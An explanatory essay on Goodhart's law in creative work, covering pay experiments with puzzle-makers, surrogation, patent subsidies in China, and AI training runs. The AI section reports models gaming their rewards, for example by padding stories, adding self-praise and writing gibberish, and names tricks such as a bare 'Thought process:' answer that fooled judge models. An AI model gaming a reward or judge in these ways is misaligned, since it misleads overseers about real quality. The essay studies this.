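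Kachelmeier and Williamson then let participants choose between quantity pay and creativity-weighted pay. According to The Alcalde, the people who chose creativity-weighted pay did well at first but soon ran out of ideas. Williamson's explanation was that some of them had one or two good ideas in mind when they chose, and concluded that they must be creative. By the end, the quantity-pay group had made as many highly creative puzzles.

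*Incentivizing Creativity* (Deason, 2017) repeated this part of the experiment and found the opposite. The two groups made similar numbers of puzzles, but the group that chose creativity-weighted pay made more that were highly creative. Neither result shows the effect of the pay rule alone, because participants chose their own groups.

### Results after a break

Kachelmeier, Wang and Williamson suspected that a single session was too short to show how pay affects creativity. They recruited 79 business students, who spent 20 minutes inventing puzzles. One group received a fixed $25 each. Members of a second group earned between $5 and $45 depending on how many puzzles they made, with an expected average of about $25. A third group earned money only for puzzles that judges rated 6 or more out of 10. The researchers told all participants that they valued puzzles rated 6 or more. Panels of eight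 other students rated the puzzles without knowing the pay rules.

When the participants returned ten days later to collect their money, the researchers unexpectedly asked them for more puzzles. For a flat $10, each person had to invent one "most creative" puzzle and could add up to ten others. The table shows averages per person for the study's two main groups.

| | Quantity pay | Fixed pay |
|---|---|---|
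| Puzzles in the first session | 24.2 | 13.5 |
| Of these, rated 6 or more | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Puzzles ten days later | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Of these, rated 6 or more | 1.4 | 0.7 |

In the first session, paying for quantity raised the number of puzzles by 79% but left the number of highly creative ones about the same, so their share fell from 20% to 10%. An employer who looked only at the total would have wrongly concluded that creative output had greatly improved. This is a small-scale example of Goodhart's law, but without the second harm that Campbell described, since the good work did not clearly suffer.

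After the break, the quantity-pay group made roughly 39 highly creative puzzles and the fixed-pay group made roughly 18. The difference is statistically significant, but the numbers are small. Eight people in the quantity-pay group made two or more of these puzzles, compared with two people in the fixed-pay group, so a few people account for much of the gap.

The published version, *Incentivizing the Creative Process* (Kachelmeier, Wang and Williamson, 2019), adds a second experiment with a break of only 20 minutes. According to UT News' *To Stoke Creativity, Crank Out Ideas and Then Step Away*, the researchers led participants on a quiet walk around campus. Afterwards the quantity-pay group again did better, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

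The reason for the later advantage is less certain. The 2014 draft attributes it to near misses in the first session (puzzles rated between 4 and 6), while the published version attributes it to trying more divergent ideas. Under either explanation, some of the extra puzzles that looked like padding on the first day were useful practice.

### Paying for the rating itself

Erat and Gneezy (2015), in *Incentives for creativity*, had each of 257 participants submit a single puzzle, so no one could gain by producing more. One group received no bonus. Participants in a second group earned $2 for each point of their puzzle's average rating from eight judges, who used a ten-point scale. In a third group, participants competed in pairs, and the higher scorer earned $4 a point while the other earned nothing. Some participants in each group had ten minutes and the others had up to an hour.

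The piece-rate bonus lowered the average rating by 0.32 points, which was not statistically significant, and the competition bonus lowered it by 0.69, which was. Lack of effort does not explain the lower ratings, because where time allowed, people worked for an average of 19 minutes under the piece rate and 17 under competition, compared with 14 without a bonus. Erat and Gneezy think people choked under the pressure.

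The researchers also checked the spread of the ratings, which would have been wider if competitors had taken risks on wild ideas. The variance was roughly half as large with either bonus as without one, so people may have been avoiding risks. If ratings were normally distributed, about 14% of puzzles in the no-bonus group would average 8 or more, against 3% under the piece rate and 1% under competition. For anyone who hopes to find a few outstanding works, this loss of highly rated puzzles would matter more than the drop in the average.

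The study also shows that such judgements are noisy. The average correlation between two judges was only 0.23. The mean rating of four judges correlated at 0.57 with the mean of the other four, which implies a reliability of about 0.7 for all eight together. That is adequate for comparing groups, but a bonus based on one judge's rating would depend mostly on luck.

Charness and Grieco (2017), in *Creativity and Financial Incentives*, found that paying people can increase creativity when the task is well defined. They gave 328 students 20 minutes for either a "closed" or an "open" task. For the closed task, students chose between writing a story that used ten given words and finding an inventive way to get from the number 27 to the number 6. For the open task, they described either a future society or something they would invent if they could create things by thinking of them.

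Some students received a flat $9. Others also received $9 but knew that five fellow students would rank their work against that of four other participants. In a third group, the tournament, the ranking also determined pay, from $15 for first place to $3 for last. Two outside judges then rated all the work from 1 to 10, without being given any criteria.

| Average rating | Closed task | Open task |
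|---|---|---|
| Flat pay, no ranking | 3.63 | 4.07 |
| Flat pay, ranked by peers | 5.08 | 5.15 |
| Tournament pay | 5.91 | 5.08 |

The ranking alone had a larger effect than the money, which suggests that status can turn a judgement into a target without any payment. Prize money added a further 0.83 points on the closed task and nothing on the open one. Charness and Grieco argue that people facing an open task don't know what would count as a better answer, so extra motivation doesn't help them. However, only the closed condition offered a mathematical option, which they acknowledge might have affected how people responded to the money.

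It's also unclear what improved. On the closed writing task, students ranked by their peers averaged 236 words, compared with 146 for unranked students, so the judges may partly have rewarded length. Length doesn't explain the tournament's extra gain well, since students in the tournament averaged only 168 words. Charness and Grieco also had two other judges apply a fixed rule that gave points for using the supplied words in rarer senses. This score didn't rise with ranking or prize money. They suggest that outside judges notice a subjective kind of creativity that the rule doesn't measure, but the students may instead have become better at pleasing judges.

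Charness and Grieco attribute Erat and Gneezy's different result to a puzzle with only one correct answer. Solving a rebus fits that description, but Erat and Gneezy's participants were designing them. The size of the stakes may explain the difference better. In Erat and Gneezy's competition, a winner with a typical rating of 5.5 received $22 and the loser got no bonus, while the prizes for neighbouring ranks in Charness and Grieco's tournament differed by only $3.

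Other experiments have equally mixed results. Charness and Grieco describe one by Bradler and colleagues in which a tournament improved performance at listing unusual uses for an object, though scores on this kind of test correlate only weakly with creative achievement. In another, by Laske and Schroeder, paying for both quantity and novelty raised both but lowered average quality. Paying for quantity alone had the same effects, so the novelty bonus may not have caused the drop in quality. Eckartz, Kirchkamp and Schunk (2013), in *How do Incentives affect Creativity?*, found that linear pay and tournaments had very small effects on a word task. The effects were equally small on control tasks, such as adding numbers, so the result is weak evidence that creative work in particular resists incentives.

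### Tolerating early failure

When a bonus makes people play it safe, changing the timing of the reward may help. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested this with a computer game in which each participant runs a lemonade stand for 20 periods. Participants choose a location, price, colour and recipe from over six million possible combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommends selling green lemonade in the business district and mentions that he never tried anywhere else. The best strategy is to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade by the school. To find it, participants must change several choices at once, and their early attempts usually earn less than following the manager's advice would.

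In the main comparison, 51 people received a fixed wage, 46 received half of their profits from all 20 periods, and 47 (the late-profit group) received half of their profits from only the last ten. In the final period, just over 80% of the late-profit group was selling by the school, compared with 60% of the fixed-wage group and 40% of the group that earned a share of all profits. The late-profit group's lead over each of the other groups was statistically significant, but the difference between those two groups was only marginally significant.

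The two less successful groups seem to have failed for different reasons. People who earned a share of all profits tended to fine-tune the old recipe, and they tried other locations in only about half of the first ten periods, compared with 82% for the late-profit group. People on a fixed wage explored more, but less systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the late-profit group.

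Ederer and Manso then gave 71 people the late-profit contract but warned them that the game would end after ten periods if their early profits were too low. The share who found the best location fell to 45%. Another 78 people played under the same terms but would receive 250 francs, the game's currency, if they were stopped early, and 65% of them found the best location.

Profit is both the goal of this game and the measure of success, and the computer calculates it exactly, without relying on a judge's taste. Rewarding profit from the start still discouraged innovation. A more accurate measure of creativity would therefore not be enough to prevent this if funders or employers applied it too early. But the experimenters already know the game's best answer, whereas a real innovator may explore for years and find nothing. The closest real counterpart is long-horizon research funding, which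 a later section covers.

Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 participants in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026. Such repeats are worth waiting for because many findings fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that attempts to replicate 274 claims from papers published from 2009 to 2018 succeeded for 151 of the claims (55%).

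### Surrogation

The quantity-pay group in the two-stage puzzle study knew from the instructions that the researchers wanted highly creative puzzles, but made many weak ones because those paid just as well. People can also lose sight of the difference between the measure and the goal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named this *surrogation*, in which managers act as though a measure were the strategic aim it is supposed to represent. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of someone who wants to be healthy, starts counting steps, and neglects nutrition and posture.

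Choi and colleagues based their predictions on attribute substitution, the theory that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. "Did customer satisfaction go up?" might become "Did the survey score go up?" In two experiments, they found that surrogation was most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of an aim, and less common when it depended on several, presumably because managers were then more likely to remember that no measure was the aim itself.

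A follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), reports that managers who had chosen the strategy were less prone to surrogation. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no detectable effect, which surprised the researchers. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) describes a product innovation experiment in which a more flexible measurement system reduced surrogation when the business environment changed quickly and investments had opportunity costs.

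People may so easily focus on measures instead of strategies because measures are easier to hold in mind. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also respond more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategies. This finding doesn't show that people mistake measures for strategies.

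Surrogation and knowing exploitation can look the same from the outside. Suppose two researchers fill their papers with rare terms to win a novelty prize. One knows that the ideas are ordinary, while the other has come to believe that a high score means a new idea. If the prize ended, the first would have no reason to continue, but the second might carry on. An experimenter could tell them apart by asking each to choose between a project with a better idea and one with a higher score, with no effect on their pay.

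The two also call for different remedies. The threat of an audit may deter the first researcher, but it won't worry the second, who sees nothing to hide. Using several measures could help the second researcher remember what the prize is for, but the first may just look for the easiest one to raise. Scientists and artists seem likely to surrogate in the same way as the managers whose decisions Choi and colleagues studied, but this is an extrapolation.

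### From short tasks to long careers

The results of these experiments disagree partly because their measures differ. Paying for quantity reliably produces more puzzles, so it looks effective on any score that adds the puzzles up. If one counts only the best puzzles, it looks useless on the first day but effective ten days later. Charness and Grieco's closed task is an exception to the view that money can't improve creative quality in a single session. The clear goal, the modest prizes or the ranking by peers could explain the exception. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Charness and Grieco did not vary the size of the prizes or offer prize money without a ranking, and they used different questions for the closed and open tasks.

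The experiments are good evidence about motivation because the researchers controlled who got which pay rule, but they are much weaker evidence about gaming because they left little room for it. The judges were new to the task and had no published formula, so participants couldn't study what earned high marks. Most participants also had no second round in which to use what they learned. Kachelmeier, Wang and Williamson decided not to offer pay for ideas from the ten days between sessions, because participants might have copied puzzles from the internet or from each other. That was sensible for a study of creativity, but it excluded the behaviour that would most concern a funder with a known formula.

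A career also leaves time for selection, which a 20-minute experiment does not. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless laboratories spread because others copied them over many generations. So the finding that paying for quantity did not harm the best puzzles doesn't imply that counting papers is harmless to science. The experiments that found no benefit from incentives don't settle the long-run question either, because a ten-day gap was enough to change which pay rule looked best.

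Some field evidence suggests that rewarding volume need not harm quality. *Incentivizing Mass Creativity* examines a serial publishing platform that began paying a higher commission to writers who produced more than a set amount in a month. Within a given book, chapters from months when the writer earned the higher commission kept a larger share of their readers. Under the old flat commission, chapters from productive months did not keep a significantly larger share. However, writers may have reached the threshold in months when the story was already going well, and a cliffhanger can keep readers without making a chapter better.

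## Training experiments with AI systems rewarded for creativity

The volunteers in the pay experiments had little chance to learn what the judges liked. An AI system in training may write a hundred thousand stories, receive a score for every one, and change a little after each batch. Training runs therefore test a measure of creativity under much more optimisation pressure than short experiments on people can. Researchers can also save copies of the system during training and look for the point where the work began to get worse while the score kept rising.

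### How training on a score works

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a language model to write short stories. No program can check whether a story is good, so they used a reward model that other researchers had trained on people's choices between pairs of stories. If a reward model of this kind gives two stories the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a reader will prefer the first with probability

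1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

An output that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these predictions fit people's actual choices.

The story-writing model then went through 200 training steps, writing about 102,000 stories in total. At each step, it wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scored them all. The training program subtracted the prompt's average score from each story's score to get the story's advantage. It then adjusted the story-writing model to make stories with a positive advantage slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. This is a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the other recent experiments described here also use or adapt.

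The training loop compares each story only with the others written for the same prompt, so a virtue or fault that all 16 share has no effect on training.

The loop also turns rare quirks into habits. Suppose one story in a thousand contains a quirk that the reward model overrates, and each training step raises the odds of the quirk by 10%. After 36 steps about 3% of stories have it, after 73 steps half do, and after 100 steps 93% do. Someone who graded a few hundred of the model's stories before training would probably never have seen it. Something like this happened when Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling chatbot with a different reward model. The share of its replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, so a grader reading replies one at a time would have had no reason to object.

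### Over-optimisation against a "gold" score

The best-known measurements of this problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by researchers at OpenAI. Collecting human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the team used a large reward model, which it called the gold model, instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. The team then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked its gold model score, which the optimisation did not use.

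The team optimised with a training loop like the one above and, separately, with a method called best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, has it write n answers, and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

Let d stand for how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's answers. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) For best-of-n, the gold score followed

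d(α − βd),

and for the training loop it followed

d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that the team fitted to the data. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Under the second, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores.

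Normally distributed noise alone would only have slowed the rise, as in the novelty prize, so the fall must have involved another kind of failure or errors with a heavier tail.

The team tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the original model. It worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty.

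These results probably understate the problem in one respect, because the gold model is itself a proxy and its mistakes count as correct. If it gave flattery high scores, the small models trained on its labels would learn to do the same, and the gold score would never show the harm.

Since then, developers have moved much of their training to tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Baldo and colleagues note that these rewards allow much longer training. A program can rarely check creative work this way, so researchers have tried to compute novelty directly or to build better critics.

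### Rewards for computed novelty

One simple way to reward an AI agent for novelty is to have a program predict what the agent will see next and set the reward equal to the prediction error. In a maze, familiar corridors become predictable and stop producing reward, so the agent moves on to unexplored ones. But if the maze contains a television showing random static, the agent may stay in front of it, because static never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*.

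Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it visits a new room and half the previous reward on each later visit, so its total from that room can never exceed 2. The agent gets a reward of 1 every time it looks at the television, for a total of 10 after ten looks.

Yuri Burda and colleagues put such a television into a virtual maze in 2018 and gave the agent a way to change the channel. The agent learned to reach the maze's goal much more slowly, although it sometimes succeeded in longer runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 1991, which is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for its prediction errors. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because it never gets better at predicting it. The word-distance test has a similar weakness, since random nouns can score well on it.

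Rewarding novelty can also work better than rewarding the objective. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this with small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method keeps and varies the networks whose robots finish closest to the exit. This usually failed in their hard maze, because dead ends brought the robot near the exit while the real route first led away from it. Their alternative, *novelty search*, kept networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had finished, regardless of how close they were to the exit. In a 2011 article, they reported that novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, and the usual method in 3.

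Novelty search avoided the noisy TV problem in this maze because robots could keep reaching new places only by learning to get around the walls, which they also had to do to reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall but kept the same reward, robots could earn it by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search rarely found the exit.

### Novel crystals

A project in materials science produced both kinds of result. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026), Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues trained an AI system that proposes crystal structures, aiming to find new compounds that might really exist. The benchmark they used counts a structure as a success if it is unlike the system's other proposals, unlike about 5.3 million known structures, and close to stable, meaning that its calculated energy is at most slightly higher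 than that of the most stable known competing materials made of the same elements.

The team tried several rewards, and each proved flawed in training. An early one favoured low formation energy, which reflects how strongly the atoms bind. The share of structures containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, but the structures were far less stable than their competitors. The team then rewarded stability relative to those competitors, with no limit on the reward. The system moved towards combinations of lithium and oxygen for which the energy calculation gave impossibly good values. With a limit in place, it moved towards combinations with few known competitors, where almost anything looks stable.

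The team responded by giving no reward or penalty to structures with fewer than 12 known competitors. The system could not be penalized for these structures, so it drifted toward them by packing atoms of a single element in unusual ways. The results counted as discoveries on the benchmark, where even magnesium atoms in a different arrangement qualified as a novel material. The final reward penalizes every single-element structure.

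The reward also included a creativity term, which gave the maximum score to structures that were both unique and novel. The table shows what happened to 2,500 structures from each version of the system. The last column is calculated from the study's percentages.

| Reward | Benchmark successes | Successful compounds | Successes with at least 12 known competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 336 | 329 | 263 |
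| No single-element penalty, no creativity term | 1,063 | 535 | 364 |
| No single-element penalty, creativity term | 939 | 437 | 344 |
| Single-element penalty, no creativity term | 982 | 962 | 844 |
| Single-element penalty, creativity term | 1,138 | 1,134 | 871 |

Without the penalty, training with the creativity term nearly tripled the number of successes but raised the number of successful compounds by only a third. With the penalty, successes rose from 13.4% of structures to 45.5%, and almost all of them were compounds. Prakash and colleagues checked the stability of 22 of this system's structures that had enough known competitors, using a more exact quantum-mechanical calculation that was not part of any reward. The results agreed with 20 of the 22 original judgements. Nobody made the materials in a laboratory, but this agreement is good evidence that the training did more than exploit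 the score.

The creativity term itself contributed less to the improvement. Training with it produced fewer successful compounds when the loophole was open and more when it was closed. But about 129 of the 156 extra successes with the loophole closed had few known competitors, so their stability is hard to judge. A likely explanation is that unfamiliar combinations of elements are both easier to count as novel and harder to check. Among the better-tested structures, the gain was about 3%, which could easily be chance, since each row of the table describes only one training run.

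A creativity term can also fail without being gamed, if it is too easy to satisfy to guide training. This happened when Prakash and colleagues put the reward from another system, Chemeleon2, into their own training program. Nearly everything their generator proposed was already unique and novel by that reward's definition, so the creativity term started at its maximum of 1.000 and ended at 0.994. Training depends on differences in reward within a group of proposals, and the creativity term produced almost none. The total reward rose by 17%, mostly because of a separate term for chemical diversity, but benchmark successes reached only 16.0%.

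Selecting for stability alone also worked poorly. The team generated 47,795 structures with the untrained system and kept the 2,500 with the best stability reward. Only 7.7% counted as successes, because most of the stable structures were already known.

### Learned critics of writing

Unlike a crystal's energy, the quality of a story or essay can't be calculated, so the reward usually comes from a model of people's preferences. The flaws that emerge in training look more like bad habits of style.

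In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two writing models from the same starting point, mainly on Chinese text. The first learned from an ordinary reward model, which gives each response a single score. The second learned from a critic that compares two responses. For each prompt, the program picked one of the model's responses at random to compare with another. The critic wrote criteria, discussed how the two responses met them, and scored both. A response earned +1 if it beat the randomly chosen one and −1 if it didn't.

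The model trained with the ordinary reward learned to pad its responses, which had an average length of 1,872, compared with 1,292 for the model trained with comparisons. It also learned to add self-praising explanations of how well its text met the user's request. These had an average length of 417, or 22% of the response, compared with 58, or 4%, for the other model. They account for more than half of the difference in total length.

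Some of the first model's responses also degenerated into gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, the highest of all the models compared. Jia and colleagues had a second evaluator for their own test questions, a reward model trained on people's preferences. It gave the first model 2.83 and the one trained with comparisons 3.84. If the researchers had relied on the public benchmark, they would have chosen the wrong model.

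An ordinary validation test would also have been misleading, because the more accurate critic was the worse training target. On pairs of creative texts that people had already compared, the ordinary reward model picked the preferred text 64.7% of the time and the comparing critic 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%. However, the two training runs also used different algorithms, which may partly explain why the model trained with the comparing critic behaved better.

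Baldo and colleagues tried to catch bad habits as they appeared. Every five steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 read 32 recent stories, each labelled as scoring above or below the average for its prompt. It looked for faults that the reward model seemed to like and described them as rules. A smaller model then checked every new story against the rules, and the reward became

reward-model score − 0.5 × number of rules broken.

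The system dropped a rule once the sampled stories stopped breaking it, which kept the list from filling up with faults that had disappeared.

GLM 5.2 found 15 faults in the stories. The first was pseudo-profound dialogue, in which characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or mean nothing. Several faults concerned length, such as stories that continued past their natural ending with one epilogue after another. In other stories, a sceptic abandoned a lifelong view after one short speech, or a twist revealed that the hero's terrible deed had secretly saved many lives. Some stories contained stray characters from foreign scripts mid-sentence.

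The faults became more common when the model was trained on the reward model alone, without the rules. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. The share of the model's private reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from also rose from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model never scored this reasoning.

To estimate the stories' quality, the team used a public creative-writing benchmark on which a language model grades 96 stories on 22 criteria.

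| | Reward model only | With evolving rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score, late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Benchmark score, best point in training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark score, average late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark score, end of training | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The model with the higher reward-model score wrote worse stories, according to the benchmark. The rules led to a gain of 5.7 points by the end of training, but stopping the ordinary run at its best point would close much of that gap. The fairer comparison is between the two runs' best points, where the gain is 3.2 points.

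It's uncertain whether readers would notice this gain, because the language model that graded the stories, GLM 5.2, had also written the rules. If it is biased against epilogues, its rules would ban them during training and its grades would favour stories without them. To check for this kind of bias, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models regrade the counselling conversations. Both models' grades also showed that the rules had helped, by about as much or more. But the team didn't have the stories regraded, and it asked no human readers about either task.

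Some of the rules are also matters of taste. One penalises stories that build a whole society as an allegory for a single emotional lesson, which would count against many good fables. Many of these habits are annoying because they are repeated, but the checking model was given one story at a time, so it couldn't distinguish a writer's first allegory from the hundredth.

In the same study, the team also tried correcting the reward model instead. For the counselling task, they built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply avoided the known faults, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% compared with 78.5%). When the team used it to train a chatbot, quality again rose and then fell, and most of the faults the rule-writing model found were different from before. Many of the earlier faults involved long-winded replies,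 whereas the new ones included replies of only a word or two, such as "Night."

### Judge errors and trained exploits

An AI judge can make mistakes even when no model has learned to exploit them. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. He started with a plain description of a man walking down a rainy street and noticing a surveillance camera, then added increasingly far-fetched language, including bodily images, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. One highly rated text described photons whispering prayers. The effect appeared in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which was new at the time. Adding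 nonsense to an argument also changed how the models assessed it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

This is good evidence that the models were poor judges of such texts, but it doesn't show where the preference came from. A reward model may have favoured ornate language during training, or the models may have picked up the association between difficult prose and literary prestige from their pretraining text. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who was not involved in the study, told the news agency AFP that it wasn't clear people were very different. Heilig is concerned that AI companies increasingly use models to judge other models' work, which could pass the preference on. This could explain why the effect persisted across versions, but so could shared training data.

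After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig also noticed that GPT had begun to describe some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had taught the model to recognise them. If so, repeating the test with the same phrases would show little about whether the model's taste had improved.

To show that a model has learned to exploit a judge's preference for nonsense, researchers would have to use that judge as the reward, observe nonsense becoming more common during training, and confirm that other readers think the writing has got worse. The experiment by Baldo and colleagues comes close, but its other reader was a language model.

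To predict whether training will find a particular flaw in the judge, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose multiplying how often the untrained model already produces the flawed kind of answer by how often the judge accepts it. They call the product *exposure*. Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them use a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the judge rewards the trick about three times per step. If another trick appears in only 0.5% of answers but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the judge rewards it about once per step. Training should favor the first trick, even though the second exploits a worse flaw in the judge.

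Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with language models judging whether an answer was correct. Some judges accepted an answer that consisted only of an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model being trained wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first taught it to use 14 of these tricks at different rates. They then ran 33 training runs with seven judges, and in 12 of them the model came to exploit at least one trick. In all 12, the trick with the highest exposure was the first to rise sharply in use, while the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. In six further runs, they taught the model just two tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components predicted different winners, and exposure predicted the winner correctly every time.

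Difficulty also mattered, as the model never exploited a trick on problems it could usually solve. When only one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, it is far above the group's average and gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each rewarded answer when six earn one. A trick therefore gets the largest advantage when honest answers rarely succeed. Creative tasks may resemble hard problems in this way when a judge reserves high marks for exceptional work, but nobody has tested this.

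The results also fit the pattern from the writing experiments, in which accuracy on existing examples was a poor guide. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges, one made by training the other further. The judge with 97.9% accuracy was fooled by a trick in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was fooled in only one because it was less likely to accept the tricks.

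Exposure predicts only which trick will take off first, and in several runs another trick with a higher acceptance rate later replaced it. It also covers only tricks that the researchers have thought to list, and in these runs they had planted the tricks themselves. In three control runs without planted tricks, the model exploited nothing in 300 steps. The formula would need adapting for writing, because a writing judge gives grades, whereas mathematics answers are either right or wrong. For Heilig's nonsense, we know something about how the judge responds but not how often a model in training would write such sentences unprompted. If it almost never does, the model might not exploit the flaw in a short training run.

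### Writing that people preferred

Rewards from learned critics can also improve writing in the opinion of human readers. Jia and colleagues applied their comparison method to a second model, which had already learned to follow instructions and reason before writing. People compared the model's responses to 166 prompts from before and after this training. They preferred the new response in 47 cases and the old one in 13, and found the two equally good in 106. A split of 47 to 13 is very unlikely to be chance, but the gain was moderate, since most responses were no better than before.

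The readers also compared this model with one trained from the same starting point with the ordinary reward. They preferred the comparison method in 28 cases and the ordinary reward in 18, with 120 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur nearly one time in five, so it isn't clear that readers could tell them apart. Yet the ordinary reward had produced padding and gibberish when training began from a less prepared model. The starting model may therefore matter a great deal. One that already writes well produces fewer strange responses for a flawed critic to reward, as the exposure formula would predict.

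The comparisons measured general preference, and the prompts included practical requests as well as literary ones, so the results don't show whether the writing became more original. Nobody checked whether the responses had become more alike, and a reader who compares two texts at a time would be unlikely to notice. The model that put "galactic" into almost every story could have done well in such comparisons on many individual prompts.

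## Before-and-after studies of patent subsidies and research assessment rules

To learn how inventors and scientists respond to a target, researchers usually have to wait for a government to change the rules. They can't run the same country twice under different rules, as they can train the same AI system twice with different rewards. Because many other things change in the same years, they usually compare the affected group with one the new rules didn't reach, and check whether the affected group changed by more. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

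Suppose patent applications in one province rise from 1,000 to 1,800 after it starts paying inventors to file, while applications in a province without payments rise from 1,000 to 1,500. The estimated effect of the payments is 300 applications, the first province's increase of 800 minus the second's increase of 500. This estimate is correct only if applications would have risen equally in both provinces without the payments. Similar growth in earlier years supports that assumption but doesn't prove it. The estimate is also wrong if the payments affect applications in the second province, for example because its inventors start selling patents to buyers in the first.

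The province paid for more applications, so getting 300 more doesn't show that anything went wrong. To detect Goodhart's law, researchers also need a measure of quality that carried no reward. Studies of patents have used later citations, the breadth of the legal protection, and whether owners keep paying to renew their patents.

### China's patent incentives

China is the best-studied case because its governments rewarded patents so heavily. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that applications for Chinese invention patents rose from just over 10,000 in 1990, about 1% of the world's total, to about 1.5 million in 2020, or 46%. Invention patents must pass a full examination. China also grants utility model patents, for smaller technical improvements, and design patents, neither of which needed a substantial review in the years studied.

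Shanghai began subsidising patents in 1999, and nearly every provincial government had followed by 2007. Some paid part or all of the fee for filing an application or having it examined. Others paid a reward, ranging from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet, once the patent office granted the patent. The national InnoCom programme offered a much larger incentive, a cut in corporate income tax. Since 2008, that cut has depended partly on how many patents a company has.

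Officials also had patent targets, so they had little reason to turn away weak applications. A national strategy issued in 2010 called for two million patents by 2015, and Beijing's government later aimed for 80 patents per 10,000 residents by 2020.

### Paying for filings and paying for grants

*Patent statistics* (Dang and Motohashi, 2013) compares the effects of the different subsidies that provinces chose, using 592,547 applications for invention patents that Chinese applicants filed between 1998 and 2008. After filing, an applicant has three years to request an examination, which costs more. If they do, an examiner decides whether to grant the patent.

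Subsidies for filing lowered the chance that an application would lead to a patent within four years, as one would expect if cheap filing attracts ideas that applicants later drop or examiners reject. Subsidies for examination raised that chance, apparently because more applicants requested examination. Rewards paid when a patent was granted also raised it.

However, the rewards paid when a patent was granted were also associated with narrower patents. A patent's claims define what it protects, and each extra component in a claim usually adds a condition. For example, "a chair with a backrest" covers more chairs than "a chair with a backrest, four steel legs and a leather cushion". A narrower claim is easier to get past an examiner but also easier for competitors to avoid. Dang and Motohashi used a program to count the nouns in each application's main claim, and found more of them in provinces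 that paid these rewards. In a smaller sample matched to company records, the narrowing was statistically significant only for foreign-funded companies.

Requiring an examiner's approval therefore discouraged one kind of gaming but seems to have encouraged another. Examiners check whether an invention is new and not obvious, not whether anyone would want to copy it.

Dang and Motohashi conclude that counts of granted patents are much less distorted than counts of applications, especially for businesses. One reason they give is that, in provinces that paid rewards, businesses with broader claims seemed to do relatively well in examinations. But this result disappeared when they left out Huawei and ZTE, which together had filed 14% of the business applications.

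Their statistical model adjusts for the year, the technology and the applicant's experience, but it allows for permanent regional differences only in the five regions with the most patents. If a province outside those five had always had weaker applicants and happened to choose filing subsidies, the subsidies could appear to have caused the weak applications.

### A tax cut for six patents

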